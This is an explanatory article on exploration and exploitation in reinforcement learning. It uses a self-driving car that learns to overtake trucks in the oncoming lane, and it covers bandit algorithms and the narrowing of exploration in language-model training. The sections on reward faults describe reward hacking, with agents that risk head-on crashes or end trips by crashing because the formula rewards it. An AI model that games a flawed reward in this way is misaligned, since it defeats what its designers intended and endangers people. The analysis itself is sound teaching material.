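# Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning, and the self-driving car that takes the wrong side of the road

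## How a driving agent learns from reward, and when the wrong side of the road pays

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. In supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, a person supplies the right answer for every training example, whereas the reward only rates the action the program took. Sutton and Barto point out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook, that this rating doesn't show whether the action was the best or the worst available, so the program has to search for good actions.

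Exploration means trying an action in order to learn about it, and exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. When the program explores, it gives up the reward it could have had from the best action it already knows, but while it exploits, it learns nothing about the alternatives. Every reinforcement learning program has to strike some balance between them.

Exploration is dangerous for a car because some untried actions end in a collision. The reward can create a separate danger that is easy to confuse with this one. A program can explore thoroughly, learn accurately what each action brings, and still settle on a dangerous action because that action earns the most reward.

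Suppose a self-driving car is following a slow truck on a two-way road. If it stays behind the truck, the trip takes 100 seconds. If it passes in the oncoming lane, the trip takes 80 seconds, 20 of them on the wrong side of the road. One pass in 1,000 ends in a head-on crash. These numbers are made up for illustration, and they are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The parts of the problem

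The agent is the program that observes the situation, chooses an action and learns from the result. Everything else is its environment, including the truck, the oncoming drivers, and the car's own engine, tyres and sensors. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. The calculation of the reward is therefore also part of the environment, even if it runs on the same computer as the agent, because it defines the task.

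A state is the description of the situation on which the agent bases its choice. Here it might include the car's speed, the gap to the truck and the length of clear road visible in the oncoming lane. An action is anything the agent can choose. Sutton and Barto show how broad this definition is with an exercise about driving, where the actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning forces on the tyres, or the choice of where to go. The truck example needs only two actions, stay and pass.

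The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be deterministic ("always stay") or probabilistic ("pass one time in ten"). The agent learns by changing its policy based on the rewards it receives.

The reward function is the formula that produces the number after each step. Suppose the car's designers want quick trips and set the reward at −1 per second, which is an ordinary choice. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that likewise receives −1 for every time step before it gets out, so it learns to get out as fast as it can.

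The agent maximises the total of its rewards, and that total over a whole trip is the return:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. Staying behind the truck gives a return of −100, and a pass without a crash gives −80.

Designers often give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps after the next one by γᵏ, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 per second, the 100-second trip scores about −63 and the 80-second trip about −55, so the advantage of passing shrinks from 20 to about 8, because the seconds saved are all at the end of the trip, where the discount is heaviest. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, leave out discounting when they judge a reward function for trips with a definite end, although nearly all the driving papers they reviewed use it as an aid to learning.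 The calculations below also leave it out unless stated otherwise.

The action value of passing is the expected return if the agent passes now and follows its policy afterwards, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An outcome that occurs once in 1,000 passes gets a weight of one in 1,000, however terrible it is. If the agent had the true action values under the best policy, it would have nothing left to learn, because it could pick the action with the highest value in every state.

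### Finding the shortcut

The car doesn't know the true values of its actions, so it works with estimates. Suppose it has stayed behind trucks many times and has a solid estimate of −100 for staying. It has never passed, and its starting guess for passing is −120. If it only exploits, it will stay behind trucks forever and never correct its guess about passing, which is wrong. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, states more generally that an agent that always exploits repeats one action in each state and can miss a better action whose current estimate is lower.

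On one trip, the agent explores by passing, although staying looks better, and gets a return of −80. If it estimates the value of each action by averaging the returns it has seen, its estimate for passing is now −80, and passing looks best. From the next trip on, passing is exploitation. Exploration and exploitation describe the reason for a choice, so the same swerve into the oncoming lane can be either.

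How much the car should explore depends on how uncertain its estimates are and how many trips remain. On its last trip, the car gains nothing by exploring. With 1,000 trips left, a discovery that saves 20 seconds a trip saves 20,000 seconds in total. Designers balance exploration and exploitation with rules that range from occasional random choices to formulas that favour actions whose estimates are uncertain.

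Longer tasks need a way to learn from each step without waiting for the end of the trip. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, and after each step applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracket measures how far the old estimate was from the reward plus the best future value the agent now estimates, and α sets how much of that error to correct. Over repeated updates, the benefit of arriving early raises the estimated values of earlier actions, back to the one where the car pulled out.

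Sutton and Barto state that Q-learning is sure to reach the true values of the best policy if the agent keeps updating every pair of state and action and the step sizes α meet some technical requirements. The guarantee holds for agents that store a separate number for each pair, which a car with camera images as input cannot do. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* notes that Q-learning eventually reaches these values even if the agent explores purely at random, though it may take a very long time. The method of exploration therefore determines how fast the agent learns and what happens while it is learning, but the policy it ends up with depends on the reward and the facts of the road.

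### When passing is the best policy

So what are the true values on this road? Suppose a crash ends the trip and costs a penalty C. In 999 passes out of 1,000 the return is −80. In the remaining one it is the seconds driven so far, counted as a loss, less C. The action value of passing is therefore about

−80 − C/1,000

against −100 for staying. Passing is the best policy whenever C/1,000 is less than 20, which means whenever C is below 20,000. (A crash also cuts the trip short. If it comes 40 seconds in, the exact threshold is 20,040.)

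A crash penalty of C = 10,000 is too small. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each second, so this penalty treats a head-on crash as equivalent to less than three hours' delay. A designer can easily make this mistake because 10,000 looks enormous next to −1.

The same inequality shows how much crash risk the agent will accept, since for a given crash penalty C it will pass whenever the chance of a crash is below 20/C. That limit is one crash in 50 passes at C = 1,000 and two in a million at C = 10 million. Knox and colleagues use this kind of calculation to find how much crash risk an agent would accept under a published reward function.

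Overtaking a slow vehicle is often legal and sensible, so a reward that ruled it out altogether would also be wrong. This pass is a bad shortcut because of the risk. If one such pass in 1,000 ended in a head-on collision, a driver who passed one truck this way each day would expect a collision within three years.

The threshold also depends on details that have little to do with safety. With the discount rate of 0.99 per second and a crash 40 seconds into the trip, it falls to about 12,000. If the programmers instead give a reward of −1 every tenth of a second, the returns become −1,000 and −800, and the threshold rises to 200,000. A crash penalty of 50,000 would therefore keep the car behind the truck in the first case but send it into the oncoming lane in the second.

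The learned policy also depends on what the agent can observe. Sutton and Barto require a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Suppose half of all passes take place on clear straights, where the crash risk is practically zero, and half on blind bends, where it is one in 500. The average is still one in 1,000. With C at 15,000, an agent that cannot tell a bend from a straight values passing at −95 everywhere, and passes everywhere. An agent that can tell them apart values passing at −80 on the straights and −110 on the bends, so it stays behind the truck on the bends. Both agents have the same reward, so part of what looks like recklessness in a learned policy can come from what the agent is unable to observe.

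### Three faults in a reward

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the behavior a reward function scores highly and the behavior its designers want. The truck example shows three forms of it, and each needs a different fix.

**The reward leaves out crashes.** It depends only on time, and the simulator lets the car drive on after a collision, so passing would be worth −80 even if every other pass hit somebody. Knox and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Amodei and others, say that leaving something out of a reward implies indifference to it. Their example is passenger comfort. If a car is rewarded only for progress towards its destination, harsh acceleration doesn't lower its reward. The −1 per second also leaves out broken traffic laws and the fright of an oncoming driver who has to brake, and it is the same in the oncoming lane as in the correct one.

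**The crash penalty is too small.** This mistake is harder to see because the code does include a crash penalty, but the time saved outweighs it. Knox and colleagues found that most of the published driving rewards they could evaluate give a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to never leaving the parking space.

Designers end up with low crash penalties because a high one can teach a beginner agent not to drive. Suppose the agent crashes on one trip in ten whichever lane it uses, and the crash penalty C is a million. Driving then incurs an average penalty of about 100,000 per trip, while sitting still until a ten-minute time limit incurs 600. The agent correctly learns to stay parked, so it gains no driving experience. Lowering the penalty gets it moving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reject this solution, arguing that the reward is part of the task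 description and shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting with a better policy, or temporarily reducing the crash penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent improves.

**The crash ends the trip without a penalty.** Many programs stop the trip at a collision. When each second subtracts a point, ending the trip early improves the score. A car that crashes at 40 seconds scores −40, which beats −80 for a successful pass and −100 for waiting. Crashing in the first second would score better still. The crash works like the maze exit, which the robot hurries to reach because it stops the losses.

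*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, isolates this effect in an environment with only three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Ending early is best in the version where every reward is −1, and continuing is best in the version where every reward is +1. The test is meant to catch algorithms with a built-in bias toward ending or continuing episodes, because such an algorithm appears to learn well on any task where its bias happens to be right.

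Sutton and Barto show the same effect in a pair of exercises. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task that never ends, but it can in a task made of separate trips, because the agent receives the constant more times on a longer trip. If we add 2 to every reward in the truck example, the car earns +1 per second. Staying behind the truck then earns more than passing it, 100 against 80, and driving in circles without ever arriving would earn even more.

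A recent experiment on a real vehicle found the opposite problem. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) train a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast round an indoor track. The reward is the car's speed minus a penalty for hitting the wall, which grows with the speed of impact. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall, and within a few seconds it drives on. The usual implementation nevertheless treats each collision as the end of the episode, so the agent learns as if it would receive no reward afterwards. Honda and colleagues call this loss a hidden collision penalty, because it appears nowhere in the reward function. They show that it equals the value of the driving that follows recovery, discounted for the time until then, so it grows as recovery gets faster. When they included the driving after recovery in the value estimates, the car learned to drive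 faster.

In their case future rewards were positive, so cutting them off acted as a penalty. At −1 per second, future rewards are all negative, so cutting them off acts as a bonus. The bonus is 40 points for a car that would otherwise have completed a pass and 60 for one that would have stayed behind the truck. Their fix would not work in the truck example, because a small car bounces off a duct hose and continues, while a head-on crash at road speed really does end the trip. The reward therefore has to penalize the crash.

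How large the penalty must be depends on which fault the designer wants to remove. The table gives the approximate return for each behaviour when a crash ends the trip and carries a penalty of C.

| Crash penalty C | Stay behind the truck | Pass, with a crash once in 1,000 | Crash on purpose at 40 seconds | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −80 | −40 | Crash on purpose |
| 100 | −100 | −80.1 | −140 | Pass |
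| 1,000 | −100 | −81 | −1,040 | Pass |
| 20,000 | −100 | −100 | −20,040 | Stay and pass tie |
| 1,000,000 | −100 | −1,080 | −1,000,040 | Stay |

A penalty of 100 is enough to stop the car from crashing deliberately, but it takes a penalty of 20,000 to stop it from risking a crash. A designer who starts at zero and raises the penalty until the car stops driving straight into things will see a dramatic improvement and may well leave it there. The car will then complete 999 of every 1,000 passes without trouble, so a short test will probably not reveal that it still takes the risk.

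What the car does in all these cases is commonly called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Knox and colleagues object that the term unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed formula. The objection is fair. Because the faults are in the formula, a better learner will not fix them and will find the pass sooner.

### Danger while learning, and danger in what the agent learns

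*13.10 Social Impact*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, summarises a list of problems by Amodei and others, including safe exploration and side effects. Safe exploration is a problem for a coffee-delivery robot because it might hit people or throw coffee while it is still learning, even if the best way of working is perfectly safe. Side effects arise if the designers specify only that the robot be as quick as possible, because the behaviour that earns the most reward may then do harm. The truck shortcut is a side effect in this sense, and a car can also do harm through exploration while learning it.

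Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, a well-known textbook example, shows the danger of exploration almost in isolation. An agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the straight line between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent takes a random action with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, but the agent keeps falling off because some of its random steps take it over. A related method called Sarsa accounts for these random steps when it estimates values, so it learns a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training.

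In the cliff task, the path along the edge is dangerous only because the agent sometimes takes random steps. Sutton and Barto note that if those steps are gradually reduced to zero, both methods end up on that path, and the agent no longer falls. Reducing exploration in the same way doesn't make the truck example safer, because the risk comes from the pass itself. The car still pulls out behind every truck, and one pass in 1,000 still ends in a crash.

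Exploitation, as well as exploration, can do harm during learning. If the truck example has a sound penalty, C = 100,000, passing is worth about −180 and staying behind the truck, at −100, is best. The agent explores once, passes safely and records −80. It then exploits that estimate trip after trip, although the estimate is far too high because the crash hasn't happened yet. The chance of 1,000 passes without a crash is about 37 per cent, so this error can last a long time. When the crash comes, the average almost always drops below −100 and the agent goes back to staying behind trucks. It has learned the right policy only after a head-on collision, and nearly all the dangerous passes on the way were exploitation.

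If the penalty is 1,000 again and the first crash comes early, on the tenth pass, the agent has nine returns of −80 and one of −1,040. These average −176, so it stops passing. But an agent that continues to explore will occasionally try passing again, and if the next 39 passes go well, the average rises above −100 and the agent returns to passing regularly. Under this reward, that is the correct behavior, since passing is worth −81 on average. The early crash had made the agent underestimate the value of passing and drive safely, and exploration corrected the estimate.

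Exploration can explain a single pass on the wrong side of the road, but not a lasting preference for it. The car keeps passing only if passing continues to look better to the agent than staying in its lane. This can happen because the agent has tried too few passes to have experienced a crash, or because the reward really does rank passing higher. More experience corrects the preference in the first case but strengthens it in the second.

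Training the car in a simulator removes only one of the two dangers. Crashes during learning hurt nobody, which makes simulators the natural place for experiments on speed, rules and the oncoming lane. But the reward function does not change, and a policy that passes on blind bends in the simulator will do the same on a road with people on it.

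## Rules for choosing between trying and repeating

The simplest setting in which exploration competes with exploitation is the multi-armed bandit. A player faces several slot machines, or arms, and picks one each turn. Each arm pays out at random around an average that the player doesn't know. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain that the name comes from the ordinary one-armed slot machine, which in the long run takes people's money as effectively as a human bandit. They considered clinical trials a worthier use of the theory. There the arms are treatments, and finding the better one means that some patients get the worse one.

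Bandit problems are simple because pulling an arm affects later turns only through what the player learns. A car that chooses among three routes to the same place every morning faces roughly this problem. Suppose each trip earns a reward between 0 and 1, higher for a quicker arrival, and the three routes average 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40. The car has to learn which route is best while making the trips.

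### How much any rule must lose

Regret is the reward lost, over all choices so far, by not having always taken the best action. After n turns it is

Regret(n) = n μ* − E[X₁ + … + Xₙ] = Σⱼ Δⱼ E[Tⱼ(n)]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, X₁ to Xₙ are the rewards received, Δⱼ is the gap between μ* and the average reward of arm j, and Tⱼ(n) is the number of times the player has picked arm j. Each trip on the second route adds 0.05 to the regret, and each trip on the third adds 0.20. A car that picks routes at random adds an average of 0.083 per trip, or about 83 over 1,000 trips, and that average never falls. With a good rule, the average regret per trip falls towards zero.

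No good rule can stop the total from growing, though. Lai and Robbins proved that

lim inf Regret(n) / ln n ≥ Σⱼ Δⱼ / KL(μⱼ, μ*)

with the sum running over all arms that are worse than the best. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from arm j reveal that its average is μⱼ and not μ*. For rewards that are always 0 or 1 it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

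The theorem covers every rule whose regret grows more slowly than any power of n, whatever the averages are. This excludes rules such as "always take route 1", which has no regret if route 1 is best but a great deal if it isn't.

The proof compares two worlds. In the real one, route 3 is the worst. The other is the same except that route 3 is slightly better than all the rest, so a good rule must end up taking it nearly every time. After only a few trips on route 3, the results look much alike in both worlds. A rule that stops taking the route too early in the real world would sometimes do the same in the other world, and lose an amount proportional to n. To keep that mistake rare enough, the rule needs about ln n / KL trips on route 3, because each trip multiplies the evidence against the other world by roughly e^KL.

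If the reward on each of the three routes is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, KL is 0.0051 for the second route and 0.081 for the third. Over a million trips, a good rule has to take the second route about 2,700 times and the third about 170 times, for a regret of about 168. Most of that loss comes from the second route, which is nearly as good as the best, because it takes so many trips to tell the two apart. These figures are rough because the theorem concerns the limit of large n.

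The logarithmic growth in regret holds for a fixed gap between the arms' average rewards. For two arms, *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives a worst-case regret of about √n over n turns, which occurs when the gap is about 1/√n. A gap that small is barely detectable in n turns, but the losses from choosing the worse arm still add up.

### Epsilon-greedy

A greedy rule always picks the arm with the best estimate so far. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated this rule in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, using three arms that succeed 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and it often settled on the wrong one. If the rule tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice, that arm's estimate rises while the untried arms stay at their starting value of 0.5. Further turns bring the estimate down towards 0.7, still above 0.5, so the rule never tries the other arms.

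Epsilon-greedy fixes this by occasionally choosing at random. On each turn, it picks the arm with the best average with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random from all the arms. Every arm keeps getting trials, so every estimate eventually becomes accurate. But the random choices never stop. With ε = 0.1, the car on the three routes loses at least 0.0083 per trip for as long as it drives, or more than 8,000 over a million trips.

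*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) shows that regret becomes logarithmic if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This is because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows like ln n, so the number of random choices does too. But to set the rate, the designer needs to know a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best, which is part of what the player is trying to find out. In the paper's experiments, with two or ten arms and 100,000 turns, a well-tuned version of this rule nearly always beat the alternatives. Its performance fell rapidly when the tuning was wrong, and no single setting worked reasonably well on every problem.

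Epsilon-greedy also wastes trials. Russo and colleagues describe a player who has tried two arms 1,000 times each, with 600 successes on the first and 400 on the second, and a third arm five times, with two successes. Epsilon-greedy explores the second and third arms equally often, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the third could easily be better.

### Upper confidence bounds

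An upper confidence bound is a value that an arm's true average is unlikely to exceed, given the results so far. Lai and Robbins already built rules on such bounds, but theirs were generally hard to compute. Auer and colleagues' UCB1 needs only a count and an average for each arm. It tries every arm once, and from then on picks the arm with the highest score

x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where x̄ⱼ is the average reward from arm j so far, nⱼ is the number of times the player has tried it, and n is the number of turns so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the player tries the arm and grows slowly while the player neglects it.

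Suppose the car has made 100 trips, and the averages it has observed happen to equal the true ones.

| Route | Average reward | Times tried | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 5 | 1.36 | 1.76 |

The car takes route 3, although it has the worst average, because five trips are too few to estimate that average well. If the average stays near 0.40, the car takes route 3 six times in a row before route 2 has a higher score. Two of the scores are higher than any reward the car could receive, but this does no harm because the rule only compares them.

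The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality for averages of bounded random numbers, which ensures that an arm's true average has at most a 1/n⁴ chance of being above its score. The rule can therefore pick a worse arm only if the results have been very unlucky or the arm's bonus is still more than half its gap. Such bad luck is rare enough to add only a constant to the regret, and the bonus falls to half the gap after about 8 ln n / Δⱼ² trials of the arm. Multiplying this number of trials by the gap and summing over the worse arms gives Auer and colleagues' guarantee that regret is at most 8 ln n times the sum of the 1/Δⱼ, plus a constant.

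For the three routes, this guarantee comes to about 2,800 after a million trips, some 16 times the 168 that no good rule can avoid. Both figures grow logarithmically. Later versions close the gap by basing the bonus directly on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for allocating patients to treatments, but researchers largely ignored it for most of the next eight decades. When rewards are 0 or 1, the player keeps two numbers for each arm, α and β, both starting at 1. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. On every turn the player draws one success rate at random from each arm's curve and picks the arm with the highest draw. A success adds 1 to that arm's α and a failure adds 1 to its β, so the curve narrows as results accumulate.

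In the example with 600, 400 and two successes, Russo and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. These are also the probabilities that each arm is the best, given the results so far. Thompson sampling therefore stops trying an arm once the evidence against it is strong, without anyone having to set an exploration rate.

It took a long time to prove that Thompson sampling works well. Agrawal and Goyal gave the first logarithmic bound on its regret for a finite number of turns in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011). In *Thompson Sampling*, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved that for rewards of 0 or 1 its regret matches the limit of Lai and Robbins, including the constant. The usual argument for upper confidence bounds doesn't carry over, because it relies on the best arm's score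 almost never falling below its true average, and a random draw falls below it about half the time. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore had to show separately that the rule is unlikely to leave the best arm untried for long.

Russo and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling on a commuter who must choose a path through a road network with 184,756 possible paths. UCB1 in the form above would have to try every path once before it could start comparing them. But each trip reveals the travel time on every stretch of road it covers, and many paths share the same stretches. Thompson sampling draws a plausible time for each stretch and picks the quickest path under those draws. It soon came close to the best possible travel time. Epsilon-greedy, which explored by choosing entirely random paths, learned far more slowly.

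### Rewards at the end of a long sequence

In most driving tasks, an action changes the situation the car faces next, and some rewards are only available after a particular series of actions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a diver on an N by N grid. The diver starts at the top left, sinks one row per step, and moves left or right each time. Every step to the right along the diagonal gives a small negative reward. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and the diver can reach it only by going right at every step.

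A diver who moves at random reaches the chest once in 2ᴺ dives on average, or about once in a million billion dives when N = 50. Epsilon-greedy does no better, because moving right is penalized and its value estimates favor moving away from the chest. Even a rule that seeks out information one step at a time fails, because once the diver has learned which action means "right" in the first cell, another step right brings a penalty and no immediate information.

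An optimistic diver assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has looked inside. It goes right whenever it knows how, and learns the best policy within 50 dives. Osband and colleagues extend Thompson sampling to such tasks. Before each dive, their agent draws one plausible set of action values and follows it all the way down. This persistence is its advantage over epsilon-greedy. About half the draws include treasure, so the agent needs about 100 dives on average.

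This affects whether a car would ever discover the shortcut. In the truck example, passing is a single decision. Suppose instead that the car decides once a second which lane to be in, and that its own lane looks better each time until the pass is complete. An epsilon-greedy car with ε = 0.1 chooses the oncoming lane with probability 0.05 each second. The chance of it doing so for 20 seconds in a row is about one in 10²⁶. Such a car stays out of the oncoming lane because it explores poorly, whatever its reward function. If designers then improve its exploration, perhaps because it is also failing to learn junctions, it may learn to overtake on bends.

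More randomness is a poor substitute for persistence. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) works out the best fixed ε for an agent that can collect a small reward nearby or a larger one some distance away. A higher ε helps the agent reach the distant reward but also keeps pulling the agent away after it arrives. If the distant reward is too small or too far away, the best ε is zero.

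### Bonuses for exploring

Another approach is to add a bonus for exploring to the reward. The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. A common form is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the strength of the bonus. Because the bonus is part of the reward, it also raises the values of earlier actions that lead to the state, so the agent will travel a long way to reach a state it has rarely visited.

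A car with cameras never sees the same image twice, so exact counts are useless to it. Pseudo-counts instead use a statistical model to estimate how familiar an image is, based on similar images the car has already seen. Osband and colleagues caution that this works well only if the model's measure of similarity matches the similarities that matter for the task.

The standard test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb, jump and dodge through long stretches without scoring. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses on it by adding each to the same learning program. Epsilon-greedy did poorly. The other methods consistently reached 2,500 points, and one based on pseudo-counts reached 5,000 within 200 million frames. Every bonus also scored higher than its inventors had reported, mostly because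 the learning program was stronger, so comparing bonuses from different papers can mislead.

A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output on the images the agent sees. The second network's error is small for familiar images and large for new ones, so it serves as the bonus. The agent trained this way was the first to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, the agent periodically found all 24 rooms of the first level.

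Many earlier bonuses of this kind reward errors in predicting what happens next. Their well-known flaw is that the error never goes away if the outcome is truly random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The researchers had predicted that such noise would attract a curious agent irresistibly, and they found that randomness can be a problem for this kind of bonus.

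*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing the agent's own ignorance, which more experience can reduce, with randomness in the world, which it can't. The paper proposes monitoring learning progress, meaning whether the agent's predictions are improving. Predictions of television noise never improve, so the agent's attraction to it fades. A self-driving car could have the same problem with the oncoming lane, which is unfamiliar and hard to predict. A bonus for prediction errors could draw the car into that lane even if passing saved no time.

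Entropy bonuses act on the policy directly. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a. For two actions it is 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0.20 when one has a probability of 95 per cent. A bonus proportional to H stops the policy from settling on one action too soon.

For a single choice, the policy that maximises expected return plus η times the entropy H picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/η), where Q is the estimated action value. With η = 10, a car that estimates the value of staying at −100 and of passing at −120 would pass on about 12 per cent of its trips. If a safe pass raised the estimate for passing to −80, it would pass on about 88 per cent. Unlike epsilon-greedy, this rule explores an action less often the lower its estimated value, but it does not account for how little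 evidence supports that estimate.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what language models try?

Much of the work on exploration in 2025 and 2026 concerns language models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics and programming problems. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and a correct result earns the reward. Each action is the choice of a token, which is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the same difficulty the diver faces. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the model has to produce a whole chain of correct steps by chance before it can learn anything. The model explores mostly by picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities.

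Training tends to use up this source of variety, because it makes rewarded answers more likely and the model then tries fewer alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one training run of an agent that searches for information. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

An entropy bonus is the obvious way to keep a model exploring, but its effect depends on when and where designers apply it. *Long-MDR* (2026) argues against using a strong bonus from the start, because the model still explores a good deal early in training and extra randomness can disrupt successful behaviour it has only just found. Falling entropy can also simply mean that the model has learned something. The method therefore waits until the reward has stopped improving while entropy keeps falling, then resumes training from a copy of the model saved before the collapse, with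 a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. *PAEC* (2026) concentrates the bonus on the tokens most likely to change the direction of the reasoning, rather than spreading it evenly over a long answer.

Researchers disagree about whether the model loses any abilities through this narrowing. They test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

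Suppose the original model solves each of two problems one time in ten, while the trained model always solves one and never the other. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 50 per cent of them on average and the original model 10 per cent. With 50 attempts at each, the original model's average rises to 99 per cent, while the trained model's stays at 50.

Nguyen (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, traces the effect to how the model gathers its own training data. Problems it already solves fairly often produce rewards and get reinforced, while problems it rarely solves produce almost none. Learning to solve some problems also makes correct answers to others less likely. The greedy bandit player has a similar problem, since it repeats an early success instead of using those trials to find out whether another option is better. When Nguyen concentrated training on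 the problems the model rarely solved, pass@k improved notably.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes the main objection, which is that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and a model with hundreds of attempts has many chances to be lucky. The paper instead counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and by that measure training helped at every value of k. This weakens the claim that trained models lose abilities, but it doesn't remove the evidence that they try fewer things, which comes from looking at the answers themselves.

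*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) measured variety in answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In 16 answers, the original model used 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model 3.2. Openings are a shallow measure of variety, but the study also had the original model write the answers with the trained model's preferred token substituted only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training while keeping more variety, and with 256 attempts it solved more problems than the trained model did. Most of the loss of variety was therefore unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

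*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond what it could solve before, if it orders the problems so that the hardest ones come within reach. It proposes giving the original and trained models the same large number of attempts at each problem, then checking whether the trained model solves problems that the original did not. On present evidence, standard training narrows what language models try, but choosing problems and placing bonuses better can undo at least part of that narrowing.

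### The rules behind the truck

With the sound crash penalty of 100,000, the car should stay behind slow trucks, but one safe pass makes passing look better than staying behind. Suppose the car uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and starts from the same pessimistic guess about passing as before. Half of its random choices are passes, so it passes on 5 per cent of trips, and the first pass comes after about 20 trips on average. That pass will almost certainly go well, and the car will then pass on 95 per cent of its trips.

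The chance of passing 100 trucks without a crash is 0.999 to the power 100, or about 90 per cent, and a car that has not crashed has learned nothing from the penalty. Raising the penalty to 100 billion would not change this, because a penalty enters the average only when a crash happens. The car needs 693 passes for an even chance of having crashed, and about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

Showing that a pass is safe enough takes still more driving. With this penalty, passing is worthwhile if fewer than one pass in 5,000 ends in a crash. To be 95 per cent confident of that from experience alone, an observer would need to see about 15,000 passes without a crash.

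Optimistic rules make the problem worse because they favour the oncoming lane for being untried. In Osband and colleagues' example, an optimistic diver assumes there is treasure until it looks, and one look is enough to find out. One try of the oncoming lane isn't enough to learn whether it is safe, because 999 tries out of 1,000 bring a reward.

Another problem is that UCB1 requires rewards between 0 and 1, so the designer has to divide the returns by about 100,000 to fit the crash in. The 20 seconds saved by a pass then shrink to 0.0002, far less than the bonus for uncertainty, so the car takes the two actions almost equally often. A crash after 500 passes would stop it from passing for only a dozen trips or so. The table shows roughly what each rule would do over a million trips behind a truck.

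| Rule | Passes | Head-on crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, starting from a guess of −120 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 51,000 | 50 |
| UCB1 | 450,000 | 450 |
| Lai and Robbins' limit | 17,000 | 17 |

The greedy car is safe only because its starting guess happened to be pessimistic. The last row applies Lai and Robbins's reasoning to this choice. Any rule that achieves low regret at every possible crash risk must keep passing until it has ruled out a risk below one in 5,000, and it can't rule that out without crashes. Better exploration can reduce the number of crashes from 450 to about 17, but no further.

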